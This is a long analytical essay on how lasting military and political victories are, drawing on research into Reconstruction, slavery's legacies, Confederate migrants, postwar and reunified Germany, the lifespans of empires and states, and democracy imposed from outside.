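The South had about four million enslaved people in 1860, roughly a third of its population. In December 1865, the Thirteenth Amendment freed those still enslaved. President Andrew Johnson let white Southerners set up new state governments, which passed "Black Codes" to limit where freed people could work and live. Congress responded in 1867 by putting ten of the states under military rule and requiring them to let Black men vote. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) made almost everyone born in the country a citizen with a right to equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth (1870) forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race. During this period, known as Reconstruction, sixteen Black men served in Congress, and Black members held most of the seats in South Carolina's lower house.

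White Southerners fought the programme with violence. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups murdered Black voters and officials of the Republican Party, which had led the Union through the war. In 1871 President Grant sent troops into the South Carolina upcountry to make mass arrests, and the Klan largely collapsed. But in 1873 white paramilitaries killed dozens of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, and the Supreme Court later threw out the few convictions. By early 1877 federal soldiers were guarding Republican governments in only two states, Louisiana and South Carolina. President Hayes, who had taken office after a disputed election, sent the soldiers back to barracks that April, and both governments fell.

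Many Black men still voted in the 1880s. Between 1890 and 1908, Southern states adopted poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that did not mention race but that officials used to exclude Black voters. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. No former Confederate state had a Black member of Congress between 1901 and 1973.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the literacy tests and let the federal government register voters itself. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black adults who were registered to vote rose from under 7% to about 60% within three years. Black voting rights were not fully restored, and in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula used to determine which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules.

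### Why abolition lasted and equal voting did not

Abolishing slavery took a war, but keeping it abolished took much less force. Slaveholders had relied on courts to enforce sales and on patrols to catch people who escaped, and after 1865 the government no longer recognised their claims. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson 2019, working-paper version) describes how planters tried to replace slavery with vagrancy laws and bans on hiring away another man's workers, which never fully stopped freed people from moving. Planters also wanted to keep labourers working in gangs, but many freed people refused to sign such contracts and became sharecroppers, who farmed a plot in return for part of the crop. Some forced labour survived, because the Thirteenth Amendment allowed it as a punishment for crime and Southern states hired out convicts, most of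 them Black, into the twentieth century.

The right to vote needed protection at every election, in thousands of places. It was also easier to violate discreetly than the ban on slavery. A registrar who failed Black applicants on a reading test could claim to be applying the law, while a state that reopened its slave markets would have openly defied the peace settlement.

The victors had also agreed far more about ending slavery than about racial equality. In 1865 only five Northern states, all in New England, let Black men vote on the same terms as white men, and voters in Connecticut, Wisconsin and Minnesota rejected equal suffrage that year. Northern Democrats opposed Reconstruction from the start. After a depression began in 1873, they won the House of Representatives, and in 1878 Congress restricted the use of the army to enforce civilian law. A last attempt to supervise Southern elections,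 a bill that passed the House in 1890, failed in the Senate.

Local landowners, by contrast, cared a great deal about the outcome and stayed. Even Johnson had at first talked of confiscating the large estates, but by 1866 there was no longer a chance of land reform, and most white Southerners kept their land. Freed people therefore often depended for their living on a landlord who opposed their right to vote.

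Abolition has lasted more than 160 years, but slavery might have ended during that time even without the Union's victory. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to allow slavery, abolished it in 1888. If an independent Confederacy would have done the same soon afterwards, the Union's victory brought abolition forward by only a few decades. But slave prices more than doubled in the 1850s, which suggests that buyers expected slavery to continue. The Confederacy's defeat may also have contributed to Brazil's decision.

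### How slaveholding families recovered

About half of the South's wealth before the war consisted of enslaved people, and emancipation took this wealth from slaveholders without compensation, except in Washington, D.C. Ager and colleagues (2021) studied whether the families who lost it stayed poorer. They matched the 1860 census, which recorded what each household owned, to a separate schedule of slaveholders, then looked for the same men in the 1870 census, their sons in 1900 and their grandsons in 1940. They compared men who had been equally rich in 1860 but had owned different numbers of slaves. If two planters were each worth $20,000, but one held most of it in slaves and the other in land, emancipation cost the first man far more.

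The table, which draws on the study's published appendix, compares larger slaveholders with equally wealthy men who had owned one slave:

| Slaves owned in 1860 | Fathers' wealth, 1870 | Sons' estimated wealth, 1900 | Grandsons' estimated income, 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 19% lower | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| 9–17 | 33% lower | 7% lower | no clear difference |
| 18 or more | 39% lower | 12% lower | no clear difference |

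These figures understate the fathers' losses because the men in the comparison group had also lost a slave. Boustan said on the Research Highlights Podcast (*The recovery of Southern wealth after the Civil War*, 2021) that the largest slaveholders lost 50 to 70% more than similarly wealthy families.

Taken at face value, the figures imply that the gap for the largest slaveholders had a half-life of less than 20 years. But the later figures do not measure wealth directly, because the 1900 census did not record it. The study instead gave each son a typical value for his occupation and place, so a man with 5,000 acres and a neighbour with 50 could both count as farmers. The 2019 version reports a similar pattern of losses when it applies this proxy to the fathers in 1870, which is reassuring, but the proxy cannot show whether the sons regained estates as large as their fathers'. The 2019 version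 also claimed that the grandsons had surpassed their counterparts in schooling and occupation, whereas the published article says only that they had converged.

These families caught up with other rich Southerners, who had fallen far behind the North. Among households in the richest 5% of the country in 1860, Southerners whose surnames were not typical of slaveholders had about 68% less wealth in 1870 than Northerners who had started with the same wealth. Their sons were still 41% behind, and their grandsons' estimated incomes were 25% lower. Ager and colleagues attribute most of this persistence to the South's weak farm productivity and slow industrialisation.

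Ager and colleagues think connections between families are the most likely reason slaveholding families caught up. Slaveholders' sons tended to marry the daughters of other slaveholders, often from families that had lost less, and relatives could lend money or find someone a position. In North Carolina, more than 60% of the owners of the new textile mills came from prominent planter or farming families. Land does not explain why slaveholding families caught up, because the families they caught up with had owned more of it. Like China's pre-revolutionary elite, slaveholding families kept other advantages after their property was taken away.

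Black Southerners had lost most of their political power before 1900, when the study finds that the sons had recovered. These dates don't fit well with the idea that these families regained their wealth and then used it to overturn Reconstruction. The end of Reconstruction may be part of why they regained it. Once white landowners controlled the state governments, they benefited from laws that gave them first claim on their tenants' crops and made it harder for workers to leave.

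### Slavery in 1860 and white opinion today

The defeated side's beliefs may have survived, as its fortunes did. In *The Political Legacy of American Slavery*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) used surveys from 2006 to 2011 of more than 40,000 white people in 1,329 Southern counties. They compared the answers with the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. Where that share was higher, white people were more likely to be Republicans and to oppose affirmative action. They also expressed more racial resentment and, in a smaller set of surveys from 1984 to 1998, colder feelings towards Black people.

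Counties with many slaves in 1860 usually have large Black populations now, and political scientists have long argued that large Black populations make white residents feel threatened. Acharya and colleagues found that the present Black share of the population explained little of the pattern. Their results became stronger when they used the land's suitability for cotton as an instrumental variable. But cotton-growing conditions also influenced where towns and industry grew, which could have shaped modern opinion separately from slavery.

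They argue that after emancipation, landowners in cotton districts suddenly needed to hold down Black workers' wages and keep them from voting, so they encouraged racist violence and policies. White families then passed the resulting attitudes on to their children. Two findings support this. White Southern parents and their children tend to hold similar racial views, and the link with slavery is weakest in places that adopted tractors early and so needed fewer Black farm workers. If the explanation is right, the hostility lasted partly because it was useful, and it faded faster where it no longer was.

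Bateman and Schickler (2023) criticised *Deep Roots*, the 2018 book that developed the article's argument, and reconsidered its treatment of emancipation as the turning point. If white people in cotton counties were already unusually hostile before the war, the later attitudes could be a legacy of slavery itself, but the failure of Reconstruction is more to blame if the hostility grew afterwards. Acharya and colleagues defend their conclusions by citing the book's several methods of identifying causes and its falsification tests.

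The counties where a large share of people had been enslaved also lie close together, in a belt across the Deep South, so Conley and Kelly's warning about spatial correlation applies. Party membership is also an awkward measure of persistence. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the Democrats were the party of segregation in the South, and white people in these counties were overwhelmingly Democrats, so the same comparison in 1940 could not have found that slavery made white Southerners Republican. The answers to direct questions about race are better evidence that something persisted.

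### Confederate migrants outside the South

Confederate ideas also spread to places that had never seceded. In the three decades after the war, about half a million white people left the former Confederacy for other parts of the country, many of them going west. About a fifth had owned slaves or came from households that had. *The Confederate Diaspora* (Bazzi, Ferrara and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened in the places where they settled.

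Migrants might have chosen places that already shared their views, which would make a simple comparison of counties misleading. Bazzi and colleagues therefore predicted how many migrants would arrive in each county. Suppose one Colorado county had a cluster of settlers from Georgia in 1870 and another had a cluster from Tennessee. If wartime damage and other local conditions then drove unusually many people out of Georgia, the first county would probably receive more newcomers, since migrants tend to follow people they know. They used only this predicted part of the migration and adjusted for how many white Southerners lived in each county in 1870.

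By 1900 these migrants averaged just 2.2% of the population in the counties where they settled. For each additional percentage point, the study estimates the following increases:

| Outcome in a county outside the South | Increase in likelihood | Share of counties with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter of the United Daughters of the Confederacy | 3.9 points | 10% |
| Chapter of the Ku Klux Klan, refounded in 1915 | 3.5 points | about 35% |
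| Confederate monument or place name | 3.1 points | 25% |
| Lynching of a Black person | 1.7 points | 5% |

An extra percentage point of migrants also made a county 2.4 percentage points more likely to lose its entire Black population. Many such places were "sundown towns", which excluded Black people by force. Bazzi and colleagues find that the migrants widened racial wage gaps and increased segregation and the imprisonment of Black people.

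Some of these estimates look too large. If we multiply the estimate for lynchings by the average migrant share, migrants would account for about three-quarters of the counties that had a lynching, though they made up only 2.2% of the population on average. For an index that combines the four outcomes, the estimates are nearly three times those from an ordinary regression. Bazzi and colleagues suggest that their method gives most weight to places with strong chains of migration, whose settlers may have been especially committed to the Confederacy. If so, the average effect elsewhere could be much smaller.

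They also argue that the effects are too large to come from the migrants alone and that other residents must have changed their behaviour, but this does not follow from these figures. One extra percentage point of migrants in a county of 10,000 people is a hundred more migrants, and a chapter needs only a few dozen members. The United Daughters of the Confederacy admitted only women of Confederate descent, so its chapters appeared where Southerners had settled.

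Klan membership records from Denver in the 1920s are more persuasive. White men born in the South were more likely to join than those born elsewhere, and so were the sons of Southern migrants. White men who lived next door to Southerners also joined more often, though people with similar views may have chosen to live near each other.

The migrants' positions probably mattered more than their numbers. They were unusually likely to become judges, police officers, clergy, teachers or newspaper owners, and they had the most influence in thinly populated counties with few established institutions. Cameron Thom, a Confederate captain from Virginia, became mayor of Los Angeles in 1882 and later helped found Glendale, an early sundown town. His wife helped start its chapter of the United Daughters of the Confederacy.

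The much larger migration of white Southerners in the twentieth century had a broader political effect. Bazzi, Ferrara and colleagues (2021) found in *The Other Great Migration* that these migrants built evangelical churches, spread right-wing media and drew their neighbours towards conservative religion.

### Did the losers' ideology outlive their defeat?

On one reading, the Confederacy lost the war but later secured much of what it had fought for, so even a total victory determines less of what follows than it seems to. The migrants' influence supports this reading, as does the success of the "Lost Cause", an account of the war that portrayed the Confederates as honourable defenders of states' rights and enslaved people as contented. Many Northerners came to accept this account.

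But the Lost Cause was a revision of what the Confederates had fought for. In 1861 their leaders openly wanted an independent country founded on slavery. By 1900 almost nobody with political power was trying to restore slavery or independence, so the Union's victory was decisive on the two questions that had caused the war.

White supremacy survived the Confederacy's defeat, and the victors had never consistently opposed it. Indiana fought for the Union, but its 1851 constitution had banned Black people from settling in the state. Indiana residents who joined the Klan in the 1920s may have been acting on an older Northern prejudice as well as on ideas from the South. The case is therefore good evidence that a victor's most radical supporters may fail to change a belief that the rest of their side shares with the enemy. It is weaker evidence that a defeated ideology can resist a united victor.

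### Losing power and giving up enforcement

The United States kept the power to enforce its rules on the South but stopped using it, whereas the Qin dynasty lost that power when rebels overthrew it. The United States was far stronger than the white South throughout the years of disfranchisement, and enforcement worked when the government seriously tried it. Grant's arrests broke the first Klan within about a year, and federal action after 1965 put most of Mississippi's eligible Black adults on the voting rolls. On this reading, Reconstruction is weak evidence about a victor that is able and willing to enforce its rules without limit.

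One objection is that harder enforcement might have produced more resistance. Bazzi and colleagues found that migrants had nearly twice as much influence where more of them came from states with widespread federal occupation. However, those states also tended to have had more slaves and more fighting, so it is unclear from the study how much of the resentment the occupation caused. Another objection is that the rapid results after 1965 are imperfect evidence of what would have worked in 1877, because by 1965 Black Southerners had built a mass movement, many Black voters lived in Northern cities, and machines were replacing farm labour.

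The other objection is that "the victor" was not a single decision-maker. The country gave up enforcement even though some of the Republicans who designed Reconstruction still wanted it. They lost the power to carry it out as voters removed some of them from office, judges narrowed their laws, and Congress limited their use of the army. A ruler with automated enforcement might not need voters, judges or soldiers to cooperate. If so, the end of Reconstruction would be a poor guide to how long the ruler's laws would last.

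The amendments stayed in the Constitution while the South ignored them. In 1930 the Fifteenth Amendment had almost no effect on Black voting in Mississippi, but in 1965 Congress used it as the legal basis for the Voting Rights Act.

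## Germany under two occupations and after reunification

The victors of the Second World War imposed two opposed programmes on Germany, unlike the Union, which imposed a single one on the defeated South. In 1949 the American, British and French zones became the Federal Republic, a capitalist democracy, and the Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic, a communist dictatorship. In October 1990 the eastern state joined the western one and adopted its laws and economic system.

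The division of Germany is history's closest test of how much the identity of the victor matters. People who had shared a language and, since 1871, a national state spent more than forty years under rival systems. Each half gives some idea of what the other might have become under a different victor. Most people who had grown up under the East German system were still alive when it ended, so researchers could use repeated surveys to track how its influence faded. They cannot do this for a medieval pogrom or a sixteenth-century conquest.

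### What defeat did to Nazi belief

Defeat destroyed the Nazi state almost at once. The Allies banned the party, tried its surviving leaders and dismissed many officials, though West Germany let most of them back into public service in the early 1950s. Opinions changed more slowly. In surveys that the American occupiers ran in 1945 and 1946, an average of 47% of respondents said National Socialism had been a good idea badly carried out.

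Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, measured the antisemitism that remained half a century after Nazi rule. They used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 that covered 5,300 people in 264 towns and included seven questions about Jews. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if, on a seven-point scale, they gave one of the two most hostile answers to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

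About 4% of all respondents met this standard, but about 10% of those born in the 1930s did. That was more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s. Old age can't explain the peak, because people born in the 1920s were older. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimate that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be committed antisemites.

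The effect also depended on what people in a town had believed before the Nazis. Being born in the 1930s raised the chance of committed antisemitism by about 4 percentage points in towns where the antisemitic parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, and by about 8 in towns where they had averaged 10% of the vote. Local numbers of radios, cinema seats and Nazi Party members made no detectable difference. Voigtländer and Voth therefore attribute most of the effect to schools and the Hitler Youth, which reached children everywhere.

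Voigtländer and Voth reached this conclusion by elimination, since there was no comparable group of German children who escaped Nazi schooling. The ages also don't fit neatly. The youngest people in the 1930s group were only six when the war ended, while men born in the 1920s, who had spent longer in Nazi schools, were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical of these men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. Two findings support this explanation. Women born in the 1920s were unusually likely to be committed antisemites, and the sample included fewer surviving men of that age from towns with more antisemitic activity. But children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and occupation, which may have shaped their views too.

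Even if Nazi schooling explains the whole difference, it had little effect on the country by the time of the surveys, because people born in the 1930s made up only about 17% of the sample. An extra 5.8 points among them added about one point to the national share. The youngest of them are now about 87, so this part of the Nazi legacy is disappearing as they die.

Some of this antisemitism may have passed to later generations. In towns where the 1930s group was most extreme, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were more antisemitic than the town's voting record before 1914 would predict. *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (Voigtländer and Voth 2012), an earlier version of the work, also reports evidence that parents passed antisemitism to their children. Younger Germans were still much less antisemitic on average. Twelve years of Nazi rule had changed many pupils for life, but the regime no longer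 controlled what their children learned at school.

### What East and West Germans want from the state

East Germany's communists had more than three times as long to shape opinion. In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)* (2007), Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln tested whether communist rule had changed what people expect from government. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a yearly survey of the same households. In 1997 and 2002 it included questions about who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. They compared how many East and West Germans answered "only the state" or "mostly the state". They classified people by where they had lived before reunification, so an East German who had moved to Munich still counted as East German.

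After decades of dictatorship, East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that in 1997 they were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to favour state provision than West Germans with similar incomes, jobs, education and families. Over the next five years the gap shrank by between 2.3 and 6.9 points, depending on the question. If it kept shrinking by the same amount each year, it would close about 20 to 40 years after reunification, between 2010 and 2030, which is why they forecast that convergence would take one to two generations.

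The gap was much wider among older people. It was 3 to 11 points among people born after 1975 and 21 to 49 points among those born in or before 1930. In the West, older people were less favourable to the state than younger ones, so age alone could not have produced the eastern pattern. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln concluded that the longer people had lived under communism, the more it had affected them.

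Self-interest explained part of the gap. The East was poorer and received large transfers from the West. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for these transfers, the gap shrank by about a quarter. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006), a summary of an earlier version, puts the share at a third. East Germans were also 11 points more likely to believe that social conditions determine what a person can achieve in life, as communist doctrine taught. East and West Germans who agreed on that question still differed over what the state should do.

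A gap of this kind can close because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views replace them. To separate the two, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln repeated the analysis using only people who had answered in both 1997 and 2002. The gap still narrowed in this group, but by about a third less on average, so they attributed about two-thirds of the convergence to individuals changing their minds and one-third to the changing mix of generations.

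### How the forecast turned out

The panel's 2017 survey repeated the questions, about a third of the way through the forecast period. The gap had nearly closed on support for the unemployed, which 74% of East Germans and 69% of West Germans wanted the state to provide. On support for families, the figures were still 48% and 35%. For the other three groups, the gap had narrowed so slowly since 2002 that closing it at the same pace would take another 98 years for the sick, 144 for the old and 208 for people who need care.

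The early trend in the gap over help for the sick was misleading. The gap fell from about 18 points in 1997 to 11 in 2002, which implies a half-life of under eight years. At that rate, only about 3 points would have remained in 2017, but the actual gap was about 10. Between 2002 and 2017 its half-life was more than 70 years, and the change was too small to distinguish from no change. This pattern can occur if one part of an influence fades quickly and another part hardly fades.

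Most of the later convergence between East and West Germans came from generational replacement, because individuals had almost stopped converging. On support for the unemployed, the gap narrowed by 6.8 points between 2002 and 2017 among all respondents, but by only half a point among people who had answered in all three survey years. Part of the convergence also came from West Germans, whose system had won, moving towards the eastern position. Their support for state provision rose on all five questions between 1997 and 2017.

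Generational replacement may not fully erase the differences between East and West either. Among about 870 people born in the 1990s, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and the old, though the result for the old was statistically weak. Being born in the East made no detectable difference. This suggests that parents matter more than surroundings, but most children born in the East have eastern parents, so a sample this small can't separate the two influences well.

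Other gaps between East and West closed, persisted or widened. Life expectancy in the East quickly caught up with the West, while economic output per person rose at first and then stalled below the western level. East Germans, especially those who had lived under the regime when young, were still less trusting than West Germans decades after reunification. They were also more likely to reject the idea that a wife should put her husband's career before her own, and this gap more than tripled in the first fifteen years after reunification.

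Voting has not converged as Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected. They cited the falling vote for the PDS, the successor to East Germany's ruling party, which won about 20% of the eastern vote in 1998 and noticeably less in 2002. But after merging with a left-wing group from the West, the party won 28.5% of the eastern vote in 2009. Its eastern support later declined. In the federal election of February 2025, the AfD, a nationalist party founded in 2013, won about a third of the vote in the eastern states and less than a fifth in the western ones. This gap shows that two populations can largely agree about unemployment benefits and still vote very differently. It is poor evidence that communist beliefs survived, because the AfD opposes much of what the PDS stood for.

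### Differences older than the border

These comparisons use West Germans to estimate what East Germans would have been like without communism. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, argue that the two populations already differed. The border did not simply follow the line where the armies met. The Allies had agreed on it in September 1944, using the existing boundaries of German states and Prussian provinces, and western troops who had advanced beyond it in 1945 handed that territory to the Soviets. It therefore separated regions with different histories, as figures from before the Second World War show:

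| Average across counties | Future West Germany | Future East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar share of the labour force, 1925 | 35.6% | 47.4% |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4% | 40.6% |
| Protestants, 1925 | 49% | 91% |
| Communions taken per 100 Protestants, 1900–1910 | 55.4 | 39.1 |
| Women in the labour force, 1925 | 32.5% | 38.5% |
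| Births outside marriage, 1937 | 6.7% | 10.0% |

Many of these differences are just as clear near the border, so comparing only places close to it would not solve the problem. Among counties within 100 kilometres of the border, the gap in the communist vote was close to 7 points.

Migration then changed who lived on each side. About a fifth of the East's population left for the West between 1945 and 1961, when East Germany built the Berlin Wall. In a 1971 West German survey, 61% of these early migrants had more than basic schooling, compared with 39% of other West Germans. They were more likely to be self-employed or white-collar workers. In later surveys, they wanted a smaller role for the state than people who had always lived in the West. Their departure would have widened the gap in opinion between East and West even if nobody had changed their mind.

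The two halves also started with different economic burdens. Becker and colleagues cite estimates that reparations cost East Germans 1,065 Reichsmarks per person and West Germans 23. By 1948 the East's industrial capital stock was 69% of its 1936 level, mainly because the Soviets had dismantled factories. The West's industrial capital stock was larger than before the war.

The dismantling and the migration distort a study of communist ideas, but they belong in a study of how much difference the victor made. They count there as effects of the Soviet victory, since neither would have happened on that scale under American occupation. Differences between East and West that predate the war are a problem for both kinds of study.

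The objection most weakens claims about the size of the gap in political views. But the earlier left-wing vote may exaggerate the problem, because the left's larger share in the East was matched largely by a smaller share for the Catholic Zentrum. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln point out that the Zentrum had supported state intervention more than the Conservatives did.

Their better answer is that individual East Germans moved towards western views after 1990, which they would not have done if the gap had come only from who had stayed in the East. This answer applies to the part of the gap that closed, but not to the part that remained in 2017, when individuals had largely stopped converging. The remainder could be a lasting effect of communism, an older regional difference or a result of selective migration, and we can't tell from the surveys how much each contributed.

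Selective migration could also explain some of the age pattern. People born before the war could leave East Germany as adults until the Wall went up in 1961, while those born after that never had the choice. If sceptics of the state were more likely to leave, the older generations lost more of them, which would also widen the gap among the old.

Findings about women's work, religion and entrepreneurship face the same difficulty, because the East already had more women in the labour force, less churchgoing among Protestants and fewer self-employed people before communism. Some economic findings are much safer. East Germans had lived with officially stable prices until a burst of inflation followed reunification, and decades later they still expected higher inflation than West Germans did. The politics of the 1920s seem unlikely to have caused that. Living standards are also fairly strong evidence.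 Output per person was similar in the two regions before the war, but by the time the communist state collapsed, the East's was less than half the West's. Becker and colleagues warn, however, that output is hard to measure in an economy without market prices.

### Why the western settlement lasted

Democracies imposed by foreign powers have often failed, though Japan's has survived. In 1945, West Germany's did not look certain to succeed. Many of its people still thought well of Nazism, and their previous democracy had lasted only fourteen years. But the 1949 constitution outlasted the western occupation, which formally ended in 1955, and is still in force, now in the whole country.

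In West Germany, prosperity came before pride in the political institutions. When a survey in 1959 asked West Germans what made them proud of their country, 33% mentioned the economy and only 7% their political institutions. By 1978, after three decades in which most people had become much richer, 31% mentioned the institutions. The Weimar Republic had only about ten years to win people over before the Depression began.

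During the Cold War, the western victors wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union, so they took little in reparations, supplied aid and brought it into NATO in 1955. Their troops stayed in large numbers until after reunification. Most West German voters supported parties that accepted the constitution, so the troops were not there to enforce it on a hostile population, as federal soldiers had been in the American South. Germans had also written most of the constitution themselves, with some direction from the occupiers, and had drawn on earlier German constitutions. In 1959 the Social Democrats, the main opposition party, dropped their remaining Marxist programme and accepted a market economy.

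The alternatives had also lost their appeal. Nazism had ended in ruin and foreign occupation, and in 1952 the courts banned a party that tried to revive it. West Germans could see what communism was like next door and hear about it from millions of refugees. The West German Communist Party's share of the vote fell from 5.7% in 1949 to 2.2% in 1953, and the courts banned it too in 1956.

We can't tell from one country which of these conditions was essential, especially since they reinforced one another, but East Germany provides a partial comparison. Its government had a powerful ally and taught its ideology in every school, but it could not match western living standards and held no free national election until it was collapsing. Soviet tanks saved it from an uprising in 1953. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept his troops in their barracks, and the regime fell within weeks.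 At the free election in March 1990, an alliance led by the eastern Christian Democrats, which promised rapid unification, won 48% of the vote. East Germans had chosen the western system, though many still wanted more from it than West Germans did.

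## How long states, empires and imposed regimes have lasted

West Germany's constitution, Confucianism and Switzerland's religious borders are famous partly because they lasted. Like published persistence studies, the well-known cases therefore make lasting victories seem more common than they are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 victories still had a visible effect after 500 years. If historians wrote about all 20 but only a tenth of the others, 17% of the victories in their books would have lasted, compared with 2% of all victories.

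Theories of why empires fall have a similar weakness. Ciliberti (2025) points out in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* that most of them offer one or more examples that fit instead of data from many periods and regions. A better starting point is a base rate, calculated by counting how long every member of a group lasted, including the obscure ones.

### The lifespans of empires

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman, 2011) used a list of empires from 3000 BC to AD 600 that the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled in the 1970s. The 41 empires on it lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover's *the fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. Their lifespans roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that an empire that had lasted 200 years was about as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted 20.

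An average lifespan of 220 years corresponds to about a 0.45% chance of ending each year. At that constant rate, half of all empires end within 152 years, and about 1% last a thousand. An empire that has lasted 500 years still has an even chance of surviving another 152.

Ciliberti repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half of them lasted at least 210. On an exponential curve with the same average, half would last at least 207. A statistical test found no significant departure from the curve, though it was somewhat less likely to detect one because he had taken the average from the same data. The curve also predicts that about six of the 168 would reach a thousand years, and he lists five that did.

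He attributes the constant risk to competition, since a long-lived empire may have learned a great deal, but its rivals have been adapting too. Size also gave empires little protection. Ciliberti measured size by the number of modern countries an empire's territory covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically ended at about their largest size. Longer-lived ones shrank over the last fifth of their lives but were still big when they collapsed.

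Individual rulers lasted a much shorter time. Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BC and 1911 also ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years.

### Whether states become more fragile with age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) found in *The vulnerability of aging states* that the risk of a state ending is not constant but rises steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then stays roughly level. They studied 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800 and found the same pattern in 291 states from another database (Resilience, *States have a shelf life of about 200 years*, 2024). By contrast, a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so few people live past 100 (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

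Scheffer and colleagues suggest that growing inequality, environmental damage and increasing complexity may weaken older states, but their statistics can't show which of these is responsible. They also point to societies that recovered more slowly from each successive crisis, such as the Pueblo maize farmers of what is now the south-western United States, who had crises in about 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer says that such data do not exist for most premodern states. He adds that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival.

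New states may seem safer than they were partly because the records have gaps. A rebel who held a province for five years and then lost it probably appears in the histories as a rebel rather than as the founder of a state. If lists of states omit many such failures, they will understate the risk of collapse in the early years, and the risk will seem to rise with age. This could distort estimates for the first few decades, but it is less likely to explain a rise that continues for two centuries.

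The conflict with Arbesman's result may be smaller than it looks, because it depends on how many states ended young. Under a constant hazard, about eight of his 41 empires should have ended within fifty years. If only five had, the shortfall could easily have been chance, so his sample was too small to rule out a rising hazard. Ciliberti's sample is four times as large and still fits a constant hazard, but it covers only empires, and it includes some brief ones, such as the Third Reich, because they are notorious.

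Some evidence also suggests that risk falls with age. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties whose lifespans followed a power law, which implies a declining hazard. But 22 dynasties are too few to distinguish a power law from an exponential curve with much confidence.

For lock-in, it matters more that neither of the larger datasets shows a state's risk of ending fall as the state ages, which would have to happen for a victor's state to become permanent. Ord argues that a mixture of fragile and sturdy states should by itself make the average risk fall, because the fragile ones tend to end first. Since the average risk did not fall, either states differed little in sturdiness or individual states became more fragile as they aged.

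### What counts as a state and as its end

All these results depend on what counts as the start and end of a state. Kemp, who worked on the ageing study and built its main dataset, defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that impose rules on a territory's population and extract resources from it by coercion. He took most of the dates from existing surveys and reference works, which rarely explain what they count as an end. An end may be the collapse of a whole society, a foreign conquest, or a coup that replaced one ruling family with another. Kemp's dataset treats Rome's change from republic to empire as the end of one state and the start of another.

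Ciliberti's data list Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Dividing Rome by dynasty as well would replace one very long-lived empire with several shorter-lived ones. The Korean Empire is among the shortest-lived entries, at 13 years (1897 to 1910). But its first emperor was already king of Korea when he changed the country's title, and his dynasty had ruled since 1392, so the state lasted 518 years if counted from the start of the dynasty.

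The longest lifespans are especially doubtful. Elam, in what is now Iran, lasted about 2,000 years in Ciliberti's data, and Venice lasted more than a thousand. Kemp excluded both from his dataset, along with 28 other polities, because their dates were too uncertain or it was unclear whether they were states. Even well-documented endings can be ambiguous. Crusaders captured and divided Constantinople in 1204, but Byzantine rulers recovered the city and held it until the Turks took it in 1453.

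Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes a stricter version of Kemp's dataset, in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. That rule is more consistent, and under it a palace coup would not count as the end of a state.

Leaving out recent states creates another problem. Scheffer and colleagues stopped at 1800, partly because many later states still exist and partly because modern states may behave differently. But a list of states that ended by 1800 can include a state founded in 1700 only if it lasted a century or less.

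The lifespan of a state would be a poor measure of how long a victor's institutions lasted, even if the dates were perfect. China's civil service examinations outlasted dynasties that these datasets count as separate states. The Communist Party still governs the state it founded, but it has abandoned much of its original programme.

### Whether foreign powers can impose democracy

*Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes, 2013) comes closer to giving a base rate for imposed regimes. It examines seventy cases from the twentieth century in which a foreign power changed another country's regime. Even when the foreign power sponsored elections and similar reforms, the country rarely became more democratic unless it was already rich, had a fairly homogeneous population and had some experience of representative government.

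The main difficulty in such research is choosing a fair comparison, because foreign powers do not pick their targets at random. Countries whose governments are easy to overthrow would probably have struggled to become democratic anyway. Monten and Downes criticise earlier studies for neglecting this and for defining intervention too broadly. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, weak or poor states are the most vulnerable to imposed regime change but the least likely to become democratic after it.

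West Germany and Japan are two of the most famous successes, and they had all three advantages. Both had been industrial powers before the war, and their populations were homogeneous by international standards. Germany had been a democracy until 1933, and Japan had held parliamentary elections since 1890. They are therefore a poor guide to what an occupier can expect in a poor and divided country. The victor's aims also mattered. East Germany had similar advantages in 1945 but spent the next four decades as a dictatorship, because its occupier did not want a democracy there.

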